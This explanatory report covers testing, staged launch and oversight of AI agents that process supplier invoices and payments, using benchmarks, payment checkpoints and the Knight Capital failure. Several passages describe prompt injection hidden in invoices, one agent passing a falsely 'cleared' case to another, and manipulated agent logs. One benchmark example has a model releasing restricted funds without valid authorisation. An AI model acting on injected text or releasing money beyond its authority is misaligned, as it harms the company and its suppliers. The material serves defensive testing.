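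*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) also grades failures by their consequences. It weights rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would look good on average.

### Running the same case again

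A language model can handle the same invoice correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the way a server groups requests can cause small numerical differences. Running each test case only once therefore does not show whether a success would repeat.

Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it completes in all k attempts. For an agent that has a 90 percent chance of success on every attempt,

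pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 100 percent

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent

A vendor who repeats a demonstration until it works is showing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The process pays each invoice once, so the error rate for payments depends on a single attempt. If the agent has to do the same reconciliation every month, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant.

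Six runs on each of 100 invoices provide less evidence than one run on each of 600, for the same reason that 30 invoices from one supplier provide less than 30 from different suppliers. Repeated runs can, however, show whether an error is random or fixed. If it is random, the company can process each invoice twice and send it to a clerk when the results differ. But if the model misreads a layout the same way every time, the two runs will agree and the error will go through. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests this with variants of the same question, such as reordered answer options, and concludes that checks based on agreement cannot detect consistently wrong answers. The company therefore cannot create its ground truth by taking the model's most frequent answer.

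Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA contains 165 general tasks that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and bookings. They measured consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes out of five score 1 and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy.

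Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Many models still gave different results when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning, so the invoice company has reason to include several wordings of the same supplier complaint in its test. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

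Studies of financial tasks report very different levels of consistency, partly because they measure different things. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three tasks, with 16 runs per condition, and counted two answers as identical only if the text matched exactly. With randomness set to zero, two small models always repeated themselves, while the largest model did so in two of 16 runs (12.5 percent). These results don't justify the paper's classification of the small models as suitable for all regulated tasks, because a model can repeat the same wrong figure. Exact matching can also understate consistency, since differently worded answers can contain the same figure. Even after 16 identical runs, up to 17 percent of outputs could still differ, by the calculation above.

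Repeated runs can differ in their decisions as well as their wording. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents had to decide whether a data sample showed that investment returns were predictable. For the three strongest models, three runs on the same sample all reached the same conclusion in 70 to 85 percent of cases. For a smaller model, all three runs agreed in 15 to 45 percent of cases.

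Other results look more reassuring. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96 percent of the variation came from differences between the responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. The value of such stability depends on how a company uses the output. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) compares two identical runs over 836 economic scenarios. Only 53 to 58 percent of the values matched exactly, but the average inflation effect changed only from 0.842 to 0.845 percentage points. A bank that needs only the average could accept this, but the invoice company has to measure consistency payment by payment because each supplier is owed the amount on its own invoice.

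### Errors over several steps

When an agent takes ten steps to resolve an exception, errors accumulate as they did with the vendor's invoices, where 99 percent accuracy per field meant 90 percent per invoice. To resolve 99.5 percent of such exceptions correctly, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95 percent of the time. Proving that for a single step would take about 6,000 error-free cases, whereas testing the complete chain takes only 598. The company should judge the process by its finished payments and use tests of individual steps to find where errors arise.

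This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing catches an error later. A fixed price check can make the chain more reliable than calculated. An early mistake can also cause later ones. The AI company Penrose found this in 2025 with AccountingBench, a test in which models closed a real software company's books month after month. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of a human accountant's after the first month, but later diverged by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. Models had recorded transactions before they understood the source data and then struggled to correct them. A one-month test would have missed most of this, so a process that builds on its own earlier entries needs a test over several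 periods.

### When accountants disagree about the answer

All these calculations depend on someone deciding whether an output is right. On contested questions, such as the software contract in MGI Research's example, there may be no single right answer. Suppose a company sells a software licence with a year of installation work for $120,000. If the two are separate obligations, the company records the licence revenue when the customer receives the licence. If they form one package, it spreads the revenue over the project. If the AI chooses one treatment and the tester prefers the other, the tester cannot automatically count the AI's choice as an error.

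A written accounting policy can settle some of these cases. *FinBalance* has unambiguous answers only because it fixes the list of accounts and the accounting policy in advance. A company can do the same and then test whether the AI follows that policy. The test does not show that the policy is right, and an auditor may still reject it.

Agreement among experts can show whether a question is clear enough to score. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently judged whether AI answers met 1,687 written criteria, such as stating the correct total. All three agreed on 89.2 percent of the criteria. Fleiss' kappa was 0.857, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the benchmark contains only tasks with a single defensible answer, and the experts were applying criteria that others had written. The results therefore show that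 people can grade such tasks consistently, but not how often accountants would agree on a new contract.

To find that out, the company could give the contract to five accountants who do not see each other's work. If all five choose the same treatment, it can provisionally count as correct, although people with the same training may share a mistake. If they split three to two, an AI answer that differs from the majority is not an error. The tester can then check only whether the AI used the right facts, chose one of the defensible treatments and pointed out that the question was open.

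An agent's confidence scores cannot make up for a shortage of test cases. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that about 80 percent of the answers given 80 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Discrimination means that correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. An agent that is right on 90 percent of invoices and reports 90 percent confidence every time has perfect calibration, but its scores don't help choose which invoices a clerk should check. In recent models, calibration has clearly improved, while discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Both measures compare confidence with known correct answers, so without those answers nobody can test whether the scores are reliable.

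The answer key can also be wrong. Earlier research found incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher and calibration better on these tasks, because the faulty key had made some agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct. A company that uses old payments as its answer key faces the same risk. If clerks got 1 percent of them wrong, a perfect process would appear to make about six errors in 598 cases and would fail. An accountant should therefore examine every mismatch before the tester counts it as an error, and also a sample of the matches, in case the clerk and the AI made the same mistake.

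### What AI agents achieve in bookkeeping tests

In the most detailed recent experiment (Benchek and colleagues, July 2026), Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, worked with Ramp, a seller of finance software, to test nine models on 160 tasks. The tasks are set at month-end in ten invented companies, each with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and documents. The models had to reconcile accounts, enter transactions, explain deviations from budget, and prepare schedules and accruals. The 42 experts who created the benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience. Each model attempted each task eight times, and another AI model graded the answers against an average of about 14 criteria per task. This grader agreed with the human majority on 97.1 percent of criteria.

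| Measure | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, average of three runs | Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% |
| Criteria met in reconciliation | Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% |
| Criteria met in data entry | Claude Fable 5 | 58.6% |
| Tasks fully correct at least once in eight runs | Muse Spark 1.1 | 21.5% |
| Tasks fully correct in all eight runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6% |

The best result for consistency corresponds to about four of the 160 tasks. No model fully solved 93 of the tasks in any run.

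In one practice task, the model gave a plausible but wrong answer when checking costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. It found a balance of zero in both the cost ledger and the main accounts and concluded that they matched. Both balances were wrong in the same way, because the firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the account for advanced costs. The model still met 11 of the 24 criteria. In another task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money.

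Benchek and colleagues classified 74 weak runs by the three best models and found no failures in tool use. Reasoning errors made up between 59 and 79 percent of each model's failures, often after the model had found the right documents. A company's own test would miss most of these failures if it checked only whether the invoice agent opens the correct files.

Test results also depend on the spending limit. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 percent of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2 percent with a budget of $50, at an average cost of $32.36. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of the higher score for $5.25. If a company lowers the budget after testing, the deployment it runs is different from the one it tested.

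The low scores do not mean that AI would get almost half of ordinary bookkeeping wrong, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately selected tasks on which three leading models had done badly. They also excluded tasks that require help from a person, although a good accountant often asks before making an assumption. Their confidence intervals treat the tasks as independent, but each group of 16 shares one company's files, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

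Vendors report higher accuracy on easier or narrower tasks. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) reports accuracy below 85 percent for every model. DualEntry sells accounting software, and its published test design includes only 13 questions on accounts payable. A model that answered all 13 correctly could still have an error rate of 21 percent on such questions.

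Digits, another software seller, tested 19 models in 2025 on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. According to Public Accountant, no general model classified more than 70 percent correctly. In a more recent Digits benchmark, the best model reached 81 percent, and 87 percent with added tools and configuration. Both vendors benefit if general models look inadequate, but the gain from configuration is plausible because past transactions and business rules contain information the model otherwise lacks. When Benchek and colleagues replaced the software that runs the agent but added no such information, the average score rose by only 1.2 points.

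The nearest evidence on payments comes from the refunds and charges in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong amounts were the most common violation for all models, more common than unauthorised changes or missing identity checks. The newest models had far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare. But the tasks concern airline customers, and an AI model judged the violations, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how many supplier payments would go wrong.

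The invented company can use such benchmarks to choose candidates, find typical failures and question a vendor's claim. It cannot put their error rates into its exposure formula, because the benchmarks contain other companies' suppliers and rules. This is true even of *Finch*, whose 172 workflows come from the actual files of Enron and other institutions. A model that ranks higher overall may also do worse on a particular task. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark solved 18 that Claude never did. It would therefore be sensible to test both on the company's own invoices before choosing.

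## How are the process and its safeguards tried out before launch?

Test invoices can show how often the agent gets the answer right, but not whether a clerk can stop a payment in time or what the agent does when the accounting system goes down for an hour. Many serious failures of AI agents in finance occur in how the agent carries out its work, such as a skipped approval or an unsafe use of a tool. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) call these process failures in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* and point out that they emerge while the agent is running. The company therefore has to run the whole process, first where it can do no harm and then with gradually more money at stake.

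### From a test system to real payments

Trials begin in an isolated copy of the accounting system connected to a simulated bank. Testers can then cut the connection halfway through a payment, or leave the agent's request for help unanswered for hours, without risking real money. Hsu and colleagues list failed tools, delayed handoffs and lost messages between agents among the situations to test.

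A test system is usually tidier than the real one, and its settings may differ. If the test login has fewer rights than the live login, an action that fails in the test may succeed after launch. Hsu and colleagues want testers to report with every result how closely the tools, data, access rights and response times matched those in the real deployment. This stage ends when every safeguard has worked, no floor has failed, and someone has compared the test settings with the live ones.

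Test data also has to stay in the test system. In October 2011, the US broker Knight Capital ran a weekend exercise with test data, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order about a much larger failure in 2012.

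The agent next replays closed periods, working through past months in their original order with the accounting records as they stood at the time. Two months contain about 84,000 invoices, with real layouts, real typing errors and two month-ends. The company's records of what it owed are now more accurate than when the clerks paid, because suppliers have since complained about underpayments and returned duplicate payments. If the agent's result differs from the corrected records on 1 percent of the invoices, an accountant has 840 cases to examine, which takes 140 hours at ten minutes each.

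During a replay, however, the tester can answer the agent's questions only if a clerk asked the same ones at the time. For example, if the agent asks the warehouse about a missing pallet, there may be no recorded reply to give it. The replay also doesn't include suppliers or invoice formats that appeared later. The replay can end when it has covered the busy periods, the error rate is within the limit, and the accountant has found the cause of every recurring difference.

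In a parallel run, the agent receives the day's invoices at the same time as the clerks, and the company records the agent's proposals without carrying them out. The clerks shouldn't see the proposals before they finish their own work, because if they copy the agent's answers, comparing the two won't reveal its mistakes. This stage shows whether the live connections work and whether the agent finishes before the payment queue closes at noon.

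The clerks' results may also be wrong. Suppose the run covers 40,000 invoices over 20 working days, and the agent and the clerks differ on 400 of them. An accountant examines the 400 cases and finds that only the clerk was wrong in 330, only the agent in 60, and both in 10. The agent therefore made 70 known errors, a rate of 0.175 percent. If the company had assumed the clerks were always right, it would have calculated a rate of 1 percent, twice the limit.

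The agent and the clerks agreed on the other 39,600 invoices, but both may have made the same errors on some of them, for example because they relied on the same outdated price list. The known errors leave 0.325 percentage points of the 0.5 percent limit for these shared errors. To show that the shared errors fit within that remainder, the accountant would have to check about 910 of the 39,600 invoices at random and find no errors, by the same calculation as for other test sizes.

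A parallel run cannot show how suppliers would react to the agent's payments, for example by disputing a short payment or resending an invoice, because the agent doesn't pay them. It also hides errors that build on each other, because the agent starts each morning with a ledger that contains the clerks' entries instead of its own. The company should set the end date in advance, include a month-end, and extend the run if it cannot explain some of the differences between the agent's entries and the clerks'.

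Only real payments can fill these gaps. In a staged release, the company launches the process with limits on the number, value and type of payments, then relaxes them step by step. If the limits are 200 payments a day and $1,000 per payment, the invoice company risks at most $200,000 a day. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator IMDA, recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring because nobody can anticipate every risk.

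At that pace, the 598 clean payments needed for a 0.5 percent limit would accumulate in three days. But a payment counts as clean only after enough time has passed for someone to notice an error, and a supplier may take a month to complain. Before raising the cap, the company has to either wait out that month or have an accountant check the payments. It also has to test larger payments and newer suppliers separately if the first step excluded them. Each step ends with a written decision to raise the cap, keep it or go back.

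### Limits, approvals and separation of duties

A tester can check whether software enforces a payment limit by deleting the limit from the agent's instructions in the test system and ordering the agent to make a payment above it. The payment should fail even without the instruction.

Limits on totals can fail even when every limit on single payments works. Suppose the daily limit is $2 million, the company has paid out $1,990,000 today, and two copies of the agent each try to send $9,000. If both check the total before either pays, both payments will pass the check, and the company will pay out $2,008,000. The tester can find this fault only by submitting payments at the same moment.

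Approvals can fail as well. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes financial agents that act on information that is relevant and correct but does not authorise the action. For example, an email in the supplier's file may truthfully report that the treasurer has agreed to a $40,000 payment. The agent still must not send the payment, which should fail unless the treasurer has recorded an approval in a system the agent cannot write to.

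*AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a design in which each approval applies to one payee, account, amount, currency and date, and the payment software checks the approval again before sending the money. If any of these details changes, the payment needs a new approval. The tester can check this by getting a payment approved, changing the account number, and trying to use the old approval.

AI agents need the same separation of duties as employees, and testers should try to get around it by having one agent send a request to another. The exceptions agent at the invoice company cannot send payments, but it can pass cases to the agent that sends them. A tester could have it pass on a disputed invoice marked "cleared" even though no person has cleared it.

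*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule for chains of delegation. If a bank's agent acts for an employee who acts for a customer, the agent may take only actions that the customer has authorised, the employee is permitted to take and the task requires. Duties should also be separated among the people around the agent, so a clerk who can edit its instructions should not review its payments.

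Invoices come from outside the company and can contain hidden text meant to manipulate the model, so the test system should include documents with such text. *AI-GRACE* treats detection of hostile content as imperfect, which means the tester also has to find out what the agent could do if it followed the hidden instructions.

### Checking each action before it happens

In July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), together with banks and technology companies, published a design for such checks called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The software first checks the agent's identity against a register. It then compares the proposed action with the institution's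 rules, chooses one of four outcomes, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

For the invoice company, the outcomes could look like this.

| Outcome | Proposed payment |
|---|---|
| Auto-execute | $800 to an approved supplier for a matched invoice |
| Observe: execute and flag for monitoring | $4,000 to a supplier who usually bills $3,000 |
| Escalate to a person | $40,000 to an approved supplier |
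| Deny | Any amount to an account not on file |

The company can test this by submitting several hundred payments whose correct outcomes it has already decided, and counting how many get a more lenient outcome. It should use "observe" with care, because if a clerk reads the flag after the money has left, the flag can help prevent later bad payments but can't stop that one.

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists the factors that determine the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the impact on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. Treblle sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, so it benefits if companies think they need more monitoring. But Boksic also relays a warning from the SAFR paper that an agent's own record of its steps can be consistent and still false if someone has manipulated the agent. Testers should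 therefore compare this record with those of the accounting system and the bank.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can submit a record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to other systems. Neither helps if another route to the bank bypasses the checkpoint, such as a page for uploading payment files by hand, so the tester should look for one and try it.

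The SAFR paper is an industry proposal, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that companies have applied the framework to uses including routine payments within set limits. A company that adopts the design still has to check whether its own thresholds stop the right payments.

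### Escalation, shutdown, reversal and logs

To test escalation, the company can give the payment agent 50 cases outside its domain, such as invoices in euros and suppliers added that morning, and count how many it refers to a clerk. For the handoff, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long the person takes to respond and then to gain control, what information the agent passes on, and what it does in the meantime. Suppose the agent asks for help at one o'clock, and the clerk opens the case at half past two and understands it at three. The payment has to stay on hold for those two hours, or overnight if nobody responds by five.

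According to the SAFR paper, which Boksic quotes, an escalation today is often only an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of what happened. An agent can also escalate too much. If it referred 300 payments a day, it would recognise nearly every unfamiliar case, but at five minutes each the clerks would need 25 hours to deal with them.

The shutdown test should interrupt a batch, for instance after 100 of 200 payments. The testers then check whether a scheduled job restarts the agent, and whether a restart sends the first 100 payments again. The clerk on duty should run this test, since the engineer who built the shutdown may not be there when the company needs it. Some failures should stop payments automatically. In *AI-GRACE*, new payments are blocked if a required control or the action log is lost. A tester can check this by disconnecting the log mid-batch.

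The company can test reversal by completing a batch of 200 payments in the test system and then undoing everything they changed, including ledger entries, supplier balances and the status of each order. Every balance should then match its earlier value to the cent. Once a real payment is complete, the company can only ask the supplier for the money back or deduct it from the next invoice. The company could measure how long the bank takes to handle a recall by sending small payments between two of its own accounts and recalling them, although an unwilling supplier could take much longer.

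An accountant from outside the project can test the log by taking 20 payments chosen at random and working out from the log alone why the agent made each one. For this, the log must contain the invoice, the supplier record as it stood at the time, the versions of the model and its instructions, the result of each rule, and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Running the model again can't replace these records, because it may produce a different answer. The company should also compare the log with the bank's records, since this test can't find payments that are missing from the log.

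### Why the chain needs its own test

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which causes other agents to order far too much or too little.

A chain can also produce a bad result when every component passes its own test. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows this with a constructed lending example. Its authors work at Santander's AI lab, but the example does not use the bank's data.

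In one model, each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy and both get an estimate of 70 points. The one with a long credit history loses 5 points for uncertainty and the one with a short history loses 15, so their final scores are 65 and 55. If the cut-off is 60, only the first applicant gets the loan. Every component passes its own check because it treats equal final scores equally, yet the lender rejects people with short histories more often than equally creditworthy people with long ones.

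Something similar could happen to an invoice if the reading model marks an amount as uncertain but its message to the matching step has no field for uncertainty. Both steps would pass their own tests, because the reading model flagged the uncertainty and the matching rule compared the numbers correctly. But if the amount was misread and happens to match the order, the payment agent will receive the invoice with no warning. To find such gaps, testers can insert 20 wrong or uncertain amounts at the reading step and count how many reach the payment file.

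### How many errors do the clerks catch?

The clerks who can stop a payment are also a safeguard, and the company can measure how well they catch errors with a seeded-error test. Testers insert known wrong payments among the agent's proposals and count how many the clerks stop. Software must remove any missed payments before they reach the bank.

Suppose the company inserts 60 errors and the clerks catch 45. They miss a quarter, so if the agent gets 0.5 percent of payments wrong, the share that goes out wrong is

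0.5% × (1 − 45/60) = 0.125%

For 2,000 payments a day, this reduces wrong payments from 10 to 2.5 a day, provided the clerks review every payment as carefully as they did in the test.

Sixty errors is a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 62 to 85 percent, so the remaining error rate could be from about 0.07 to 0.19 percent. The average can also hide large differences between clerks. If four clerks each saw 15 of the errors and caught 15, 14, 12 and 4, the total would still be 45, but on the last clerk's shifts about 0.37 percent of payments would go out wrong.

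The calculation assumes that seeded errors resemble real ones. A tester who adds a zero to an amount makes an error that almost anyone would notice, but an agent's real mistakes often look plausible. If half of the real errors are harder to spot and clerks catch only 30 percent of those, while catching 75 percent of the rest, 0.24 percent of payments go out wrong, almost twice the calculated rate.

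The replay is a good source of realistic errors, because testers can recreate the agent's mistakes in current invoices. Even these errors are probably easier to catch than average. The replay revealed them only because the clerks had paid the right amount at the time or someone later corrected the payment, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

How often the seeded errors appear can also affect the results. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a clerk who reviews 200 payments a day would see about one real error a day, so seeding 60 errors at the same frequency would take 60 days. If the company inserts six a day for ten days instead, the clerk may look harder because errors keep turning up. The test should at least use the normal workload, since a clerk may miss far more errors with nine seconds for each payment than with two minutes. A clerk who stops every payment would catch all 60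 errors, so testers also need to count the correct payments that clerks stop.

Approval records provide weaker evidence. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long a reviewer takes, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows exactly what will change. A clerk who approves every payment within two seconds is almost certainly not reading them. If a clerk takes a minute and never rejects anything, the clerk may be inattentive or the agent may have made no mistakes, and the only way to tell is to see whether the clerk catches known errors.

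Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people who monitor a competent system become slow and disengaged, and tend to approve by reflex. Hsu and colleagues draw this conclusion from Bainbridge's analysis of people who supervise machines, experiments on complacency, and studies of drivers who take over from an automated car. IMDA considers automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It advises companies to define which actions need approval and to audit the human reviewers regularly.

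None of this gives a catch rate for payment clerks, so the company has to rely on its own test. Ten days is also too short to show how far the clerks' attention will fall over months of mostly correct payments. It would therefore be prudent to require the agent to meet the 0.5 percent limit on its own, before any review, and to treat the clerks' catches as a margin of safety.

Clerks also need enough time to act. Under the claim for payment release, they can stop a payment from noon until the file goes to the bank at five. Testers should record when the clerks stop each seeded error, including on days when someone is ill or the bank closes early. They should also try to stop some payments in the last few minutes, because the payment software may already have built the file while the clerk's screen still accepts the command. In that case, the reversal window closes before the override window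 does.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Several safeguards failed together at Knight Capital, in conventional trading software that didn't use AI. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones, sent these to the market and was supposed to stop once the original order was filled. According to the SEC's order against Knight, the router failed on the day the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for retail orders.

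Knight's new code for the programme was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested afterwards whether the old function still worked.

From 27 July 2012, Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time. They missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The programme did not open until 1 August, so installing the code in stages gave Knight no experience with live orders under the programme.

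Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems automatically sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop.

The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Senior staff noticed the growing positions on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and gave inaccurate figures at high volume. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

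| Fault | Check that could have caught it | Equivalent for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| One server lacked the new code | A second technician compares all eight servers | Compare every running copy of the agent with the inventory |
| Old code could still run and had lost its counter | Delete it, or retest it after the change in 2005 | Remove unused payment routines and retest the rest |
| Nobody acted on 97 warnings | Send a trial warning and see who responds | Trigger an alarm and time the response |
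| The router sent far more orders than it should have | Compare outgoing orders with incoming ones and halt on a mismatch | Compare the payment file with the approved invoices before five |
| The account limit did not stop orders | Exceed the limit in a test | Submit a batch above the daily limit |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | Rehearse the removal, and set rules for disconnecting the system | Stop the queue first, then practise returning to the old version |

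The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, or acting on the emails, could have prevented the event, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. The benefit of rehearsing the removal is an inference from what went wrong.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company that tests only the safeguards it already has can make the same mistake. The invoice company should also assume that the payment agent sends the same file 50 times and work out what would stop it.

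Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). It was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The launch decision

Suppose the trials at the invoice company produced these results for payment release.

| Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: no attempt at a prohibited action | None in 1,200 test runs, and software blocked every prohibited command that testers sent themselves | Pass |
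| Floor: no payment missing from the log | The log and the simulated bank's records matched for every payment | Pass |
| Floor: no payment sent after a clerk has stopped it | The simulated bank received 3 of 40 stopped payments | **Fail** |
| At most 0.5% of payments wrong | 70 known errors in 40,000 invoices, and none in a sample of 910 agreed ones | Pass |
| Reviewers tested at normal workload | Clerks caught 45 of 60 seeded errors while reviewing 200 payments a day | Record the result and its range |
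| Completed batch can be undone | Staff reversed 200 test payments and restored every balance | Pass |

The company cannot launch payment release because three payments went out after clerks had stopped them. The software built the payment file at 4:50, but the clerks' screen kept confirming stops until 5:00, and all three stops were made in those last ten minutes. A clerk who stopped a fraudulent invoice at 4:55 would therefore believe the money was safe when the payment would still go out. The other 37 stops worked, and the agent's error rate is well within the limit, but neither result can make up for failing a minimum requirement.

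The head of accounts payable can still approve the other parts of the process. Reading and matching can start unattended, and the exceptions agent can make proposals for clerks to approve, because clerks will still release every payment themselves. To fix payment release, the technicians change the software so that it builds the file at five, after the screen has stopped accepting commands. The testers then repeat the 40 stops and add 60 more in the last 15 minutes. They also rerun the log and shutdown tests, because the repair affects the same software.

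If everything passes, the first release covers 200 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, to suppliers the company has paid for at least a year. One clerk checks the payments between noon and five, with 90 seconds for each. The clerk who caught only four of 15 errors does not review alone. The cap stays in place for at least 30 days after the first 600 payments, and if the process attempts a prohibited action, the company ends the release that day. Reviewing all 2,000 payments this way would take ten clerks. If the company doesn't want to pay for ten clerks, it needs evidence beyond these trials that the remaining payments can safely go out unattended.

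## Why does an autonomy assessment go out of date?

Suppose the invoice company repairs its payment software, passes the repeated tests and gradually raises its limits until the agent releases all 2,000 payments a day. The autonomy assessment supporting this is based on tests of one deployment in one period. The model, its settings, the invoices, the volume, the clerks and the rules can all change after that. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can leave its tested bounds without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

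Only some of these changes affect the agent's accuracy. A new model can raise the error rate, but a new access right can make each error more expensive without changing the rate, and inattentive clerks let more of those errors through. A company that tracks only accuracy would miss the last two problems.

### The supplier changes the model

Companies that use a hosted model depend on its supplier, which can offer a new version, retire the old one so that customers have to switch, or change the model without changing its name.

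*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On a task that involved deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The researchers instructed both models to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged four characters, and it classified almost every number as composite. It got about half the numbers right because half were composite.

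Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction slightly reduced accuracy in March and raised it by 15.8 points in June. A company's instructions may also stop working when the model changes, because the company adjusted them until one version followed them. If the invoice company tells its exceptions agent to list the delivered quantities before proposing an amount, the next version may skip the list and propose a wrong amount.

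The June version of GPT-4 may still have been able to identify primes if given different instructions. That matters for judging AI progress, but a company that kept its old instructions would still have received the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues compared dated versions that customers could tell apart, so their results show what can happen when a company moves to a new version, but not that a supplier secretly changed one. They also cite ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5 percent. Some variation occurs without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in Chen and colleagues' repeated tests, the same version gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases. By comparison, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers on a second maths task changed between March and June.

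Researchers have since observed a model's behaviour change while its name stayed the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used the model named "gpt-5-chat-latest" in OpenAI's programming interface and repeated the test two months later under the same name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The word "latest" suggests that OpenAI may switch the name to a newer model, so a company can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version if the supplier offers one.

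A dated model version helps only while the supplier keeps it available. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, reports that the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro available through Google's cloud service changed twice while the researchers were designing their test, and that Google phased out earlier ones. In two of the most harmful categories, the June 2025 version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

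Neither study is about finance, and a model can change how it talks about conspiracies without changing how it reads invoices. Outside researchers ran both studies, and they could see that behaviour had changed but not what the supplier had done to cause it. The invoice company would be in the same position if its supplier did not tell it about a change.

### New tools and access rights

An agent can become more dangerous while the model stays the same. Suppose the invoice-reading model misreads the supplier's bank account on one invoice in a thousand. At launch, each error wastes a few minutes, because the misread number does not match the account on file and the invoice goes to a clerk.

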